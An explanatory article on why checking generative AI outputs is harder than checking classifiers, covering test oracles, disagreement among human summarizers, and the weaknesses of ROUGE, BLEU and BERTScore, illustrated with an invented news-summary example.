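# Turning "correct" into runnable checks for generative AI, and why it is harder than for classifiers

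## How a classifier is checked, and what that check assumes

A generative model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, is a program that produces new text, code, images or actions in response to a request. People who build or use these models want to know how often the output is correct, but they may have thousands of outputs at a time, more than anyone will read. So they write checks, which are procedures that take an output and return a verdict (pass, fail or a score) without a person reading it.

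To write a check, someone has to turn the word "correct" into steps a computer can run. For classifiers, an older family of machine-learning systems, this takes one line of code. A classifier sorts each input into one of a handful of categories, such as spam or not spam for an email, or cat or dog for a photograph. A generative model that summarizes a news story could return any of an enormous number of texts. Many of them would be fine, but usually nobody has written down what makes a summary fine. Most methods for checking generative models are attempts to recover some of what the classifier's one line of code provides.

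### One hundred emails

Take a spam filter. Before the test, a person reads 100 emails and marks each one "spam" or "not spam". That mark is the label, the single stored answer for its email. The filter then sorts the same 100 emails without access to the labels, and a short program compares the two, email by email:

```
passed = (output == label)
```

Suppose the person marked 20 emails as spam and 80 as legitimate, and the filter flagged 18, including 15 that the person had marked as spam. The results fill the four cells of a table called a confusion matrix.

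| | Filter's output: spam | Filter's output: not spam |
|---|---|---|
| Label: spam (20 emails) | 15 true positives | 5 false negatives |
| Label: not spam (80 emails) | 3 false positives | 77 true negatives |

The simplest summary of the table is accuracy. scikit-learn's *Metrics and scoring*, the guide to a widely used Python library, defines it as the average of the one-line comparison, counting 1 where output equals label and 0 where it doesn't. Precision and recall look only at the spam:

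- accuracy = (true positives + true negatives) / all emails = (15 + 77) / 100 = 92%
- precision = true positives / everything the filter flagged = 15 / (15 + 3) ≈ 83%
- recall = true positives / everything labeled spam = 15 / (15 + 5) = 75%

Accuracy alone can mislead. A filter that never flagged anything would still score 80% on these emails, and Google's course page on the three metrics gives a more extreme example: if only 1% of inputs belong to the rare class, a useless model that always answers "no" scores 99%. Accuracy also treats both kinds of mistake alike. Many filters compute a score for each email and flag those above some threshold. If a higher threshold meant the filter flagged only 12 emails, all of them spam, precision would rise to 100% and recall would drop to 60%, but accuracy would be (12 + 80) / 100, still 92%. Someone worried about finding a job offer in the spam folder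 would much prefer the higher threshold.

All of these numbers add up verdicts on individual outputs. People argue about which number suits a given job, but nobody needs to argue about whether the classifier got email number 37 right. With generated text, the hard part is judging each output.

### When the check itself is wrong

The filter can be wrong about an email, and the check can be wrong about the filter. A false rejection happens when a check fails an output that meets the requirement. A false acceptance happens when a check passes an output that doesn't. (False positives and false negatives, in the table above, are the filter's own mistakes.)

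Suppose a labeler marked a newsletter as spam, but the recipient had signed up for it. If the filter correctly leaves the newsletter in the inbox, the check marks this wrong, which is a false rejection. If the filter flags the newsletter as spam, the check marks this right, which is a false acceptance. Because the filter has only two possible outputs, a wrong label makes the verdict wrong whichever one it gives. But each wrong label causes only one wrong verdict, which limits the error in the measured accuracy. If 2 of the 100 labels are wrong, exactly 2 verdicts are wrong, and the filter's true accuracy is between 90% and 94%.

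This tidy situation depends on four conditions, which testers of classifiers rarely have to spell out:

1. There are few possible outputs, and the tester can list them all in advance.
2. Each input has one right label.
3. Someone fixes that label before the model runs.
4. Equality settles the matter: the output matches the label or it doesn't.

Fixing the labels in advance saves work, because a person who reads the 100 emails once can test a thousand filters with them, including filters not yet built. It also prevents any filter's answer from influencing the labels. Checking whether an answer equals its label takes no judgment, so the same pair always gets the same verdict.

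These conditions belong to the task, so they also apply when a language model is the classifier. *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software* (Dobslaw, Feldt and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reads issue reports, which are users' complaints and requests about software, and gives each one of four labels: BUG, FEATURE, INVALID or DUPLICATE. The prompt asks for only the label, and a length limit cuts off long replies. The basic check confirms that the answer is exactly one of these labels, with nothing added. A full-sentence reply fails even if it describes the report correctly. A model that always answered BUG would pass, because the check covers only the form of the answer. To catch that model, the tester again needs stored labels.

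### The oracle problem

Software engineers use the term "test oracle" for whatever decides whether a program's output is right. The spam filter's oracle is the stored labels plus the equality test. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) traces the term to work by William Howden in 1978.

The oracle problem is the difficulty of getting the right answers to check a program's output against. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) illustrates it with a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. Given 1900, the function returns false. To judge that correct, a tester must already know that 1900 was not a leap year, because a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400. That rule is easy to look up, but for most programs the right answers are not known in advance, and working them out by hand takes a lot of effort.

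In 1982 the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker described an extreme case, which she called non-testable programs. People write these programs to find an answer they don't have, and Barr and colleagues cite her reasoning that anyone who already had it would not bother to write the program. By "non-testable" she meant that the output could not be checked in the ordinary way, against a known answer, not that the programs could not be tested at all.

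Barr and colleagues also give definitions that apply to the spam filter. They write D for the oracle a tester actually has and G for the "ground truth", an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer and that nobody can know except in trivial cases. D is sound if everything it accepts is right, or D(a) ⇒ G(a), so a sound oracle makes no false acceptances. D is complete if it accepts everything that is right, or G(a) ⇒ D(a), so a complete oracle makes no false rejections. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a check that fails everything is sound and a check that passes everything is complete. They note that test oracles can't, in general, have both. Correct labels with an equality test do achieve both, but only on the 100 emails that somebody labeled, so they can't be used to check the filter's answer on any other email.

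One way to test a classifier without knowing the correct answer is to compare two runs that should agree. For example, adding a blank line to the end of an email should not change whether a filter calls it spam. Testers call this kind of rule a metamorphic relation. It needs no label and will catch a filter that behaves erratically, but a filter that calls every email legitimate also satisfies it.

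Generative models make the problem worse. *Software Testing of Generative AI Systems* (Aleti, 2023) points out that their outputs often have no single correct answer, and that human evaluators may disagree about how good the outputs are. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) argues that correctness is often "distributional rather than point-valued" for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks over many steps using software tools. An agent may give different but equally acceptable responses to the same query, and what counts as acceptable may depend on whether the reader is a product manager or a technical lead.

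That phrase covers two difficulties, and the much easier one is that a language model may answer the same request differently from one run to the next. Dobslaw and colleagues separate atomic oracles, which judge a single run, from aggregated oracles, which judge several and combine the verdicts. A tester might require that nine runs in ten pass or, where safety is at stake, that none fail. None of the six open-source testing tools they examined had an explicit way to combine repeated runs on the same input, but counting how many runs pass can fill that gap. If a spam filter answers "spam" in nine runs out of ten on the same email, each answer can still be checked against the same label.

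Counting does not solve the other difficulty, which is that many different outputs are right. Ten runs of a summarizer may give ten different summaries, and each must be judged separately. An equality test against one stored summary would very probably reject all ten, including the good ones. For summaries and other open-ended text, Dobslaw and colleagues suggest replacing equality with looser tests, such as similarity scores, searches for required facts, or another language model as judge. They add that a judge model can itself return different verdicts on the same text.

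Language models are already widely used to supply the missing oracle for ordinary software. Mughal and Bilal reviewed 83 studies in which a language model writes the oracle or acts as one, and just over half reached their verdicts without a specification, a written description of what the program should do. Some of those verdicts rest on what the code already does, others on whatever the model absorbed in training. Mughal and Bilal advise asking what one would point to in defending the verdict. For the spam filter, one can point to a person who read the email and called it spam.

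An experiment in *Nexus* (2025) suggests that the expected output is the hardest part of a test to produce. The researchers had GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, write complete tests from plain-language descriptions of programming problems, then sorted the faulty tests by hand. On HumanEval, a standard set of such problems, 88.89% of the errors were wrong expected outputs and the rest were invalid inputs. On the other problem sets, wrong expected outputs made up roughly 80% or more of the errors. Far stronger models now exist and would presumably make fewer errors of both kinds, but the split is still informative because these problems had right answers and the model was given their descriptions.

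### The same trouble in earlier machine learning

There is a good case that none of this is new. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 144 papers from before the current chatbots and called the oracle problem in machine learning "particularly pernicious". In *An Approach to Software Testing of Machine Learning Applications* (2007), Murphy, Kaiser and Arias applied Weyuker's idea to programs that rank devices by how likely they are to fail. They had no answer key for arbitrary data, so they used a second version of the same program, which Weyuker and her co-author Davis had called a pseudo-oracle. They ran Perl and C versions of one ranking algorithm on the same data, found that the rankings differed where values were missing, and traced the difference to a sorting bug in the Perl code.

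Murphy and colleagues wanted to know whether the code followed its algorithm, and set aside whether the algorithm learned well. The predictions could be checked later by recording whether each device failed or kept running. In much of the older work, the difficulty is similar. A right answer exists or will exist, but getting it is slow or costly, so more time and money reduce the problem.

The condition that each input has one right label fails for many classifiers. Two radiologists can read the same scan differently, though a biopsy might later settle the question. Whether a comment is toxic depends on who reads it and where, and no later event will settle it. *You Are the Only Possible Oracle* (Groce, Kulesza and colleagues, 2014) studies classifiers whose correctness only one person, the user, can judge. A spam filter is arguably one of them, as the newsletter example showed. Such disagreement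 is common enough that scikit-learn includes a statistic, Cohen's kappa, for measuring agreement between two human annotators.

Even in these cases, the list of possible outputs is short. If seven out of ten people call a comment toxic and three don't, a tester can store that split, and it covers every answer a classifier can give about the comment, because there are only two. Free text has too many possible outputs for this approach. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10<sup>200</sup> possible strings of fifty words. Nearly all are gibberish, but the sensible ones are still far too many for anyone to mark in advance, and a vote on one summary does not automatically settle the verdict on the next. A tester would need a description of the acceptable set, meaning all the outputs that would meet the requirement, rather than a longer list of labels.

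Machine translation and automatic summarization are better counterexamples. A sentence has many good translations, and by the early 2000s researchers in both fields were scoring open-ended text against human-written versions. The objection is right that the problem of many correct outputs is older than chatbots, and testers of generative models have inherited many of their tools from people who had already struggled with it.

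The remaining difference is in how well the requirement is known. A translation system had one task, which people could roughly describe as keeping the meaning and writing fluent French. Researchers could pay translators to produce reference versions of a fixed set of sentences and reuse them for years. A general-purpose chatbot gets a new task with every message. When a person pastes in a draft and types "make this sound better", nobody has written down what "better" means, and the person may not know until the second or third attempt comes back wrong.

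## Why two different summaries can both be correct

Summarizing a news story is a far narrower task than "make this sound better", but it already has many right answers. Take this invented news item, which will serve as the example from here on:

> The city council voted 7–2 on Tuesday to close Mill Bridge for eleven months from March. Repairs will cost $4 million. Buses will detour over King Street, and shop owners on the east bank fear losing customers.

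Suppose someone asks for a one-sentence summary and gets three candidates:

- Summary A: "The council voted to close Mill Bridge for eleven months from March for repairs costing $4 million."
- Summary B: "Mill Bridge shuts in March; buses will use King Street and east-bank shops fear losing trade."
- Summary C: "The council voted to close Mill Bridge for eleven weeks from March for repairs costing $4 million."

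Summaries A and B are correct. Summary C is Summary A with "weeks" in place of "months", and it is wrong. A driver who relied on it would expect the bridge to reopen by early summer, but it will stay shut until about the following February.

| Fact in the news item | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mill Bridge will close | yes | yes | yes |
| The closure starts in March | yes | yes | yes |
| It lasts eleven months | yes | no | wrong |
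| The council voted for it | yes | no | yes |
| The vote was 7–2 | no | no | no |
| The vote was on Tuesday | no | no | no |
| Repairs will cost $4 million | yes | no | yes |
| Buses will use King Street | no | yes | no |
| East-bank shop owners fear losing customers | no | yes | no |

A and B together contain seven of these facts but share only two, that the bridge will close and that it will close in March. The only words they share are "Mill", "Bridge" and "March". A and C differ by only one word. So C, the wrong summary, looks much more like A than B does, even though B is correct. This is a problem for any check that scores an output by its word overlap with a stored text.

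Someone who takes the bus over Mill Bridge would probably prefer B because it includes the new route, though they might also want to know the length of the closure, which B leaves out. The city's accountant would probably prefer A because it includes the cost and the length of the closure. They can disagree about which summary is better without either of them thinking that A or B is false.

### From one label to a set

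The same input can have one right answer for one task and many for another. In *We Need Better Evals for LLM Applications*, Andrew Ng gives the example of customer emails. A tester can check whether a model sends emails to the right department by recording the right department for each one and counting matches. But the same emails can have many good summaries and many bad ones.

For the routing task, the right answer is a function of the input. For the summary, the thing to aim at is a set of texts, and the set depends on more than the input:

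```
classifier:   pass if output == f(input)
summarizer:   pass if output ∈ S(input, user, purpose)
```

The symbol ∈ means "belongs to", and S is the acceptable set. S depends on the purpose as well as the user because one person can need different things at different times. The accountant may want Summary A at work and Summary B before catching the bus home.

Nobody can list this set, even for a three-sentence news item. The table has nine facts. Suppose a summary has room for four and must include the bridge closing. That leaves 56 ways to choose the other three. If each fact can be worded in five ways, there are 56 × 5<sup>4</sup> = 35,000 possible summaries, not counting changes in the order of the facts. Some would be silly choices, and a check has to separate those from the good ones even when both are new.

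The extra inputs, user and purpose, cause a different problem because most checks receive only the source and the summary. Suppose Summary A is acceptable to the accountant, but the bus passenger, who needs to know where the bus will go, can't use it. A check without information about the reader has to return the same verdict for both. Passing A is a false acceptance for the passenger, and failing it is a false rejection for the accountant. Improving the check's logic won't fix this, because the missing information isn't in either text.

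Summary C is easier to judge because it contradicts the news item, which puts it outside the acceptable set for anyone who wants to know what the item reported. A check can reject some outputs this way without knowing anything about the reader. Accepting an output is harder because a summary without errors may still not be useful.

### Wording and randomness

Two correct summaries can differ for at least four reasons: different wording, varying output from the same prompt, different choices of content, and requirements that nobody stated. People often attribute every difference to vague language or unpredictable models, but the causes are worth separating because better engineering can largely deal with the first two, while the other two require someone to make a decision.

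The most obvious reason is that two summaries can state the same fact in different words. *The Pyramid Method* (Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown, 2007) compares six human summaries of an industrial espionage case involving General Motors and Volkswagen. All six include the fact that an executive named Lopez left GM for VW. One writer described his "hiring" by VW, another wrote that "he left GM for VW", and a third had him and seven other executives moving "to VW overnight". Readers can easily recognize the common fact. A check that reliably recognized paraphrases could also match these versions, without anyone having to decide what the summary is for.

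Comparing summaries gets harder when a change of wording slightly changes the meaning. Lin and Hovy, in *Manual and Automatic Evaluation of Summaries*, ask whether a description of an earthquake with thousands "feared dead" is equivalent to one with 3,000 and perhaps 5,000 people killed, and the answer isn't obvious. Passonneau and Nenkova (2003), in *Evaluating Content Selection in Human- or Machine-Generated Summaries*, show four people's summaries of the same articles about Philippine Airlines, which put the airline's debt at $2 billion, $2.1 billion or $2.2 billion. They treat all four mentions as the same piece of content. That seems reasonable for a general reader, but one of the airline's creditors might object. Better software can recognize that two phrases mean nearly the same thing, but whether the difference matters depends on what the reader will do with the number.

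Huo and colleagues list varying output separately from the oracle problem. A tester who can check one output can check several and count the passes, as with the spam filter. But removing the randomness would not settle what is acceptable. If the model returned Summary A every time, the bus passenger would still not know where to catch the bus, and the tester would still have to decide whether that matters.

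### How far human summarizers differ

If there were one best selection of facts, careful people would tend to find it. Researchers have tested this since at least 1961, often by asking several people to mark the most important parts of the same article and counting how often the marks coincide, so that differences in wording don't affect the result. Three such studies are *The formation of abstracts by the selection of sentences* (Rath, Resnick and Savage, 1961), *Fast Generation of Abstracts from General Domain Text Corpora* (Zechner) and *Automatic Text Summarization by paragraph Extraction* (Mitra, Singhal and Buckley). The details of the 1961 study in this table come from Passonneau and Nenkova's account.

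| Study | Articles and people | Task | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rath and colleagues | 10 *Scientific American* articles, 6 people | Choose 20 sentences per article | All six agreed on 1.6 of the 20 on average (8%) |
| Zechner | 6 newspaper articles of about 22 sentences, 13 people | Choose the 5–7 most relevant sentences | 49% average overlap between one person and another |
| Mitra and colleagues | 50 encyclopedia articles, 2 people per article | Choose the most important fifth of the paragraphs, or at least five | 46% average overlap |

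The 8% figure comes from a much stricter test than the others, because all six people had to pick exactly the same sentence. If six people each independently had a 65% chance of choosing a given sentence, all six would choose it only about 8% of the time. The other two studies compare people in pairs and find agreement a little under half the time.

That is better than chance. Two people who each picked six sentences at random from an article of 22 would overlap by about 27%. Mitra and colleagues also tried random paragraphs, always including the introduction, and these overlapped with the human choices by 22% to 39%, depending on which of the two people they used for comparison. So people agree partly on what matters, but still differ on much of what to include.

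Two people making different choices doesn't show that both choices are acceptable, since one of them may have done the job badly. These figures can't rule that out, because the researchers counted matching choices and did not ask each person whether they would have accepted the other's selection.

But many of the differences are probably near-ties. Zechner also had people score every sentence for relevance from 1 to 5 before choosing, and the correlation between scores was statistically significant for 76 of the 78 possible pairs of people. They largely agreed about which sentences were more relevant, yet their selections only half matched. Mitra and colleagues suggest this happens because people marked more paragraphs on a first reading than they were allowed to keep, then often found it difficult to choose which to cut and became somewhat arbitrary. Similarly, Hardy, Narayan and Vlachos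 (2019) say in *HIGHRES* that one source can have several equally good summaries because the important content doesn't all fit.

People also disagree with themselves. According to Passonneau and Nenkova, the judges in the 1961 study matched their own earlier selections only 55% of the time. Each judge seems to have been choosing among several acceptable options, since differences in judgment or job between people can't easily explain why one person's selections change.

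### Fifty summaries of one news report

Counting sentences is crude, because two different sentences can contain the same fact. *Examining the consensus between human summaries* (van Halteren and Teufel, 2003) compared facts instead. The study collected 50 summaries, each about 100 words long, of one 600-word BBC report on the killing of the Dutch politician Pim Fortuyn. Dutch students wrote 40 of them, and researchers with native or near-native English wrote the other ten.

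They then broke the summaries down into small pieces of information, which they called factoids. "Was murdered" and "was shot dead" both contain the factoids that there was an attack and that the victim died, but only the second contains the factoid that the attacker used a gun. Pieces of information that always appeared together counted as one factoid, because splitting them would not help to tell the summaries apart.

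Each summary contained between 32 and 55 factoids, and the whole collection contained 256 different ones. Only three appeared in all 50 summaries, and together they amount to "Fortuyn was murdered." Nineteen appeared in at least half. Since every summary had at least 32, every writer included at least 13 factoids that most of the others left out. To build a consensus summary of about 100 words, van Halteren and Teufel had to accept any factoid that at least 30% of the writers had included.

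They looked for clusters of similar summaries to see whether the writers fell into camps, each summarizing from its own point of view, and found only a few small clusters. This helps tell the causes apart because, if all of the variation came from writers imagining different readers, one might expect groups such as those interested in the election and those interested in the police investigation.

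Van Halteren and Teufel also found that when a tester uses one person's summary as the standard, the ranking of other summaries depends heavily on whose summary the tester picks. They ranked the 50 summaries by how well their factoids matched a single summary, then ranked them again using a different one. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings were the same, and 0 that they were unrelated. The average was 0.20, and some pairs went as low as −0.51, which means that summaries near the top of one ranking tended to be near the bottom of the other. They estimated that they would need 30 to 40 summaries to get a reasonably stable ranking.

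These numbers have several limitations. They come from one article, and most of the writers were students working in a second language. When van Halteren and Teufel built standards from ten summaries at a time, those by the ten researchers gave more consistent rankings (average correlation 0.74) than sets of ten from the students (0.55 to 0.63). The total of 256 also depends on how finely one splits the information. And 87 of the factoids weren't in the BBC report. Some were true, such as that the suspect had made no statement, but others were mistakes, such as that the police had arrested him on the scene. So some of the variation was error, and a summary doesn't belong in the acceptable set just because a person wrote it.

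A follow-up study by Teufel and van Halteren, *Evaluating information content by factoid analysis*, added an article on the Iraqi invasion of Kuwait, with 20 summaries. The correlation between rankings from two single standards was higher this time, at 0.48, and the study estimated that a tester needs 20 to 30 summaries, fewer than the earlier estimate. The amount of disagreement evidently varies a lot from one text to another. But for both articles, the list of factoids kept growing as the number of summaries increased, with no sign of leveling off, so collecting more human summaries gives a better but never complete picture of the acceptable set.

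The length of a summary also affects how much people agree. Passonneau and Nenkova cite work by Jing and colleagues in which people agreed well when making very short summaries and less well when making longer ones. The amount of source material may also matter. Lin and Hovy report agreement of about 40% between human summaries of single documents and about 29% between summaries of several documents at once. The Fortuyn summaries are consistent with this pattern, since everyone included the murder but differed in what else they included.

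A tester could probably get nearly everyone to agree that a summary of the Mill Bridge item must include the closing of the bridge. For the other facts, the tester could ask many people for summaries and give more credit for facts that more of them include, which is the idea behind the Pyramid method. A check can then apply those weights without a person reading each output. A tester who doesn't want to run such a survey can decide that the cost matters and the vote count doesn't. In both cases, people decide what matters, and a better check would only apply their decision more accurately.

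### Requirements that nobody stated

The people in most of these studies were asked for a general summary. In practice, people usually want a summary for a particular purpose, which they often don't mention. Doshi-Velez and Glassman, in *Contextual Evaluation of AI*, give the example of two people who need a summary of the same patient's history. One is looking for chronic conditions, and the other wants to know whether a new treatment might cause harm. A summary that suits the first could leave out a drug the second needs to know about. Every statement in it might be true, and the reader couldn't tell from the summary that something was missing.

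In *ASPECTNEWS*, Ahuja, Xu and colleagues (2021) measured how much a stated purpose changes which sentences people choose. They took news articles about earthquakes and frauds, cut each one to ten sentences, and asked five people to pick the sentences that suited a particular interest. For earthquakes, the interest was either the location or the recovery and aid efforts; for frauds, it was either the penalty or how the fraud worked. They then compared the three sentences picked most often with the sentences that best matched the article's existing general summary.

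The two selections had little in common. Ahuja and colleagues divided the number of sentences that appeared in both selections by the number that appeared in at least one, a measure called Jaccard similarity, and got averages between 0.20 and 0.27. Two three-sentence selections that share one sentence would score 0.20. For each of the four interests, the selections matched exactly in only one or two articles out of 100. Even an excellent general summary would have served these readers poorly.

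Stating the purpose reduces disagreement over content but doesn't end it. People were told the purpose, yet of the sentences that at least one person chose, only about 7% were chosen by all five people, and about 20% were chosen by just one. In pilot studies, people were often unsure how notable information had to be to belong in the summary. So "for readers interested in the recovery effort" narrows the acceptable set a good deal but still leaves many summaries in it, which is why it helps to treat choice of content and unstated purpose separately.

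Unstated requirements can also concern what a summary may add. Suppose a fourth summary of the Mill Bridge item correctly mentioned that the bridge had closed for repairs ten years ago. A local reader might find this helpful, but an editor who asked for a summary of the item and nothing else would want it removed. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) reports that human writers more often add outside material on purpose, to give context, while language models more often make it up. A check that allows only what is in the source therefore penalizes human writers more for their additions. An instruction like "use only the article" would settle whether that is fair, but people rarely think to include one.

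Doshi-Velez and Glassman argue from cases like these that when personal context matters this much, the best evaluation is by the user, at the time of the task. They argue that tests done in advance can only reveal that a model is probably bad, since one that does well might still fail the next user. They add that users may not fully understand their own goals yet, so asking for the purpose up front won't always work.

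This seems right for one-off requests, such as when a person pastes in an article and types "summarize this". It is less convincing when the same purpose recurs. A transit agency that sends passengers a summary of every road closure can decide once that each summary must include the replacement route. Summary A would then fail and Summary B would pass, and a programmer could write a check for that rule in an afternoon.

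## Comparing an output with reference answers

The transit agency could write its rule down because it knew what its passengers needed. Testers often can't state a rule, but they can write or collect an example of a good output. Such an example is called a reference answer, and it takes the place of the classifier's label. The check keeps its one-line form, with a looser comparison:

```
passed = similarity(output, reference) >= threshold
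```

*Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) describes a method for question answering that counts an answer as correct if its similarity score reaches a chosen threshold. Choosing how to compute the similarity is harder than choosing the threshold.

### Exact match and normalized match

The strictest option is exact match, the same equality test that worked for the spam filter. Suppose a tester asks a model how many council members voted on Mill Bridge and stores the answer "9", since the vote was 7–2. Exact match passes "9" and fails "nine", "9." and "9 members".

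Testers therefore usually normalize both texts first, which means rewriting them in a standard form. A program might convert everything to lower case, strip the punctuation and turn number words into digits, so that "nine" and "9." both match the reference answer "9". Each rule removes some false rejections but can add false acceptances. For example, stripping all punctuation also turns "−9" into "9" and "1.5" into "15". Spelling rules can't match "seven in favor and two against" to "9", because that requires adding the two numbers.

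Normalizing works when correct answers differ only in form. It can't help with Summaries A and B, which report different facts.

### Counting shared words

For longer texts, the traditional solution is to count the words or phrases that the output shares with the reference. The best-known such scores are BLEU, used mainly for translation, and ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin introduced for summaries in *ROUGE* (2004). Both are still very common. In *References Matter* (2025), Casola, Liu and colleagues found ROUGE in 79% of the summarization papers they examined from three language-processing conferences in 2023 and 2024. In *Prompt-Driven Code Summarization* (2026), Farjana, Cheng and Mastropaolo reviewed 29 studies in which language models describe computer code, and 22 of them reported a word-overlap score.

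The simplest version, ROUGE-1, counts single words:

- overlap = Σ min(times the word appears in the output, times it appears in the reference), added up over all the different words
- precision = overlap / number of words in the output
- recall = overlap / number of words in the reference
- ROUGE-1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The minimum prevents an output from earning extra credit by repeating a word. Summary A contains "for" twice, so an output with ten copies of "for" would get credit for only two.

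Now take Summary A as the reference. It has 17 words, and so do B (counting "east-bank" as two words) and C. Summary C shares 16 of them, so its precision and recall are both 16/17 and its ROUGE-1 is 0.94. Summary B shares only "Mill", "Bridge" and "March", so it gets 3/17, or 0.18. The wrong summary easily beats the correct one, and the other common scores give the same result:

| Score, with Summary A as the reference | B (correct) | C (wrong) |
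|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1: single words | 0.18 | 0.94 |
| ROUGE-2: pairs of neighboring words | 0.06 | 0.88 |
| ROUGE-L: longest series of shared words in the same order | 0.18 | 0.94 |
| BLEU: runs of one to four words | 0 | 0.83 |

No threshold makes this check accept B and reject C. At 0.5 it rejects B and accepts C. At 0.15 it accepts both, and at 0.95 it rejects both, along with nearly everything else that isn't a copy of A. Using Summary B as the reference doesn't help much either. A and C then both score exactly 0.18, because B contains neither "months" nor "weeks".

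### Comparing meanings instead of words

ROUGE gives no credit for synonyms. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) replaces the exact word match with a comparison of vectors. A language model called BERT turns each word into a vector, a long list of numbers that depends on the word and its neighbors. Words that people use in similar ways tend to get similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

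BERTScore takes each word in the output, finds the most similar word in the reference, and averages these similarities to get precision. It does the same for each word in the reference to get recall, then combines the two as ROUGE-1 does. On outputs from 363 translation and image-captioning systems, BERTScore matched human judgments better than earlier scores did. It would presumably give Summary B some credit for "shuts", which means much the same as "close" in Summary A.

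It probably gives Summary C credit for "weeks" too. "Weeks" and "months" appear in similar sentences, so their vectors are likely to be similar. Suppose their similarity is 0.9 and the other 16 words match at 0.99, slightly below 1 because the words around them have changed. Then C scores (16 × 0.99 + 0.9) / 17 ≈ 0.98. Even if "weeks" matched nothing, C would still score 0.93. In an average over 17 words, one wrong word can lower the score by at most about 6%, however much it matters to the reader. A variant in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives rare words more weight, but this probably wouldn't help much here because "months" is not rare.

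Those similarities are invented, but experiments show the same effect. In *Agent-as-Judge for Factual Summarization of Long Narratives* (2025), researchers had GPT-4o put a factual error into every sentence of some human-written movie summaries by swapping a few words. Compared with the originals, the altered summaries scored 92 out of 100 on BERTScore and 82 on ROUGE-L. A score designed to check facts fell from 95 to 41. The researchers deliberately kept the rest of the wording the same, which made this a hard test for similarity scores, but Summary C differs from A in the same way.

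Ha, Favre and Portet (2026), in *MedMeta*, found something similar without editing the outputs. They gave seven language models the abstracts of the studies behind 81 medical meta-analyses, which are papers that pool the results of earlier studies, and asked for each paper's conclusion. They then negated the factual claims in the abstracts and repeated the test, and the models wrote false conclusions based on the false evidence. Judge models graded the conclusions against the published ones, giving averages of 2.6 to 3.2 out of 5 with the true evidence and about 1 with the negated evidence. The BERTScore averages hardly differed, at 0.835 to 0.855 with the true evidence and 0.840 to 0.845 with the negated evidence. For five of the seven models, the false conclusions had a slightly higher average BERTScore than the conclusions from true evidence.

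BERTScore carries some information about content. *Text-Preserving Lossy Text Compression* (2026) reports an experiment in which a language model reconstructed texts after a program had deleted part of them, and people counted how many of the original facts survived. Across 54 reconstructions, BERTScore and the share of surviving facts were clearly correlated (0.78). But in the most heavily cut texts, where only 3% of the facts survived, BERTScore was still about 0.84, while ROUGE-L fell to 0.14. A text with a seemingly high BERTScore may therefore be missing almost all of the original facts.

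### Adding more references

If one reference covers too little of the acceptable set, a tester can collect more references. Suppose the tester adds Summary B as a second reference and, as is common, keeps each output's highest score against any reference. B now scores 1, but C still scores 0.94, because adding a reference can't lower an output's highest score. A new correct summary, "Expect no traffic on Mill Bridge for eleven months starting in March", gets a ROUGE-1 of 0.41 against A and 0.28 against B, so it still scores far below C. Averaging the scores instead would lower C to 0.56, but it would also lower the new summary to 0.34. Extra references can reduce false rejections of outputs that resemble them, but they do little to catch a near-copy with one wrong word.

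A defender of ROUGE could fairly reply that testers mostly use it to compare systems over hundreds of documents. Unlucky scores might then average out, and a system that picks the important facts should share more words with the references overall. Casola and colleagues tested how well this works, using three collections with several human summaries of each document:

| Collection | Documents | Human summaries of each | Systems compared |
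|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 100 news articles | 11 | 16 systems from 2017–2019, 4 language models |
| GUMSum | 48 documents in 12 genres | 5 | 4 language models |
| DUC2004 | 489 news articles | Usually 4, up to 75 characters long | 4 language models |

The four language models were Claude 3.5, GPT-4o and two small open models, all far behind current ones.

Casola and colleagues first scored the human summaries against one another. The average ROUGE-L was only between 25 and 29 out of 100, although human summaries should score well if similarity to a reference measures quality. The scores also depended heavily on the writer. For a typical SummEval article, the highest and lowest ROUGE-1 scores for human summaries were about 35 points apart, compared with less than 20 points for the systems' summaries.

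They then tested the rankings by picking one human summary per document at random as the reference, ranking the systems by average score, and repeating this 100 times. The table gives the average correlation between pairs of these rankings. BLEURT is a version of BERT trained further on human ratings.

| Score | SummEval | GUMSum | DUC2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
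| ROUGE-L | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| BERTScore | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| BLEURT | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

A correlation of 0.51 means that two rankings agree on the order of about three-quarters of the pairs of systems, compared with half by chance. So two teams testing the same 20 systems on the same 100 articles with ROUGE-1 could easily disagree about which of two systems is better, just because they used reference summaries by different people. Van Halteren and Teufel had found this instability within a single article, and averaging over 100 articles evidently reduces it but does not eliminate it.

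More references made the rankings steadier. On SummEval, ROUGE needed five to ten references to be about as stable as BERTScore with one. The other two columns are less reliable, because four systems form only six pairs and a single swap changes the correlation by a third. They still suggest that BERTScore isn't always stable. Casola and colleagues suspect that the DUC2004 rankings were so steady because the summaries had to be very short.

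A stable ranking can still be wrong, so they also compared the scores with human ratings of coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. SummEval came with expert ratings of its 16 older systems. For GUMSum, three master's students rated the language models' summaries and the human ones. For individual summaries, the correlations between scores and ratings ranged from weak to nonexistent. On the older systems, each added reference improved them. On the language models, extra references made no difference or made the correlations slightly worse. (The paper's conclusion says that more references consistently improve agreement with people, which is broader than this result supports.)

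Casola and colleagues cite earlier work showing that these correlations fall as the outputs get better, and the GUMSum ratings suggest why. The students rated the human summaries 4.22 out of 5 for relevance on average, and the four models' summaries between 4.07 and 4.26. Three of the four models scored higher than the humans on coherence. When a system writes badly, making its summaries more like human ones usually improves them, and extra references show more fully what human summaries are like. Once its summaries are as good as the references, a difference may be an improvement or just another reasonable choice of facts. More references then make the measure of resemblance more accurate, but resemblance is no longer much of a guide to quality. I think this explanation is likely but not proven, because the two collections also differ in genre, raters and number of references.

 

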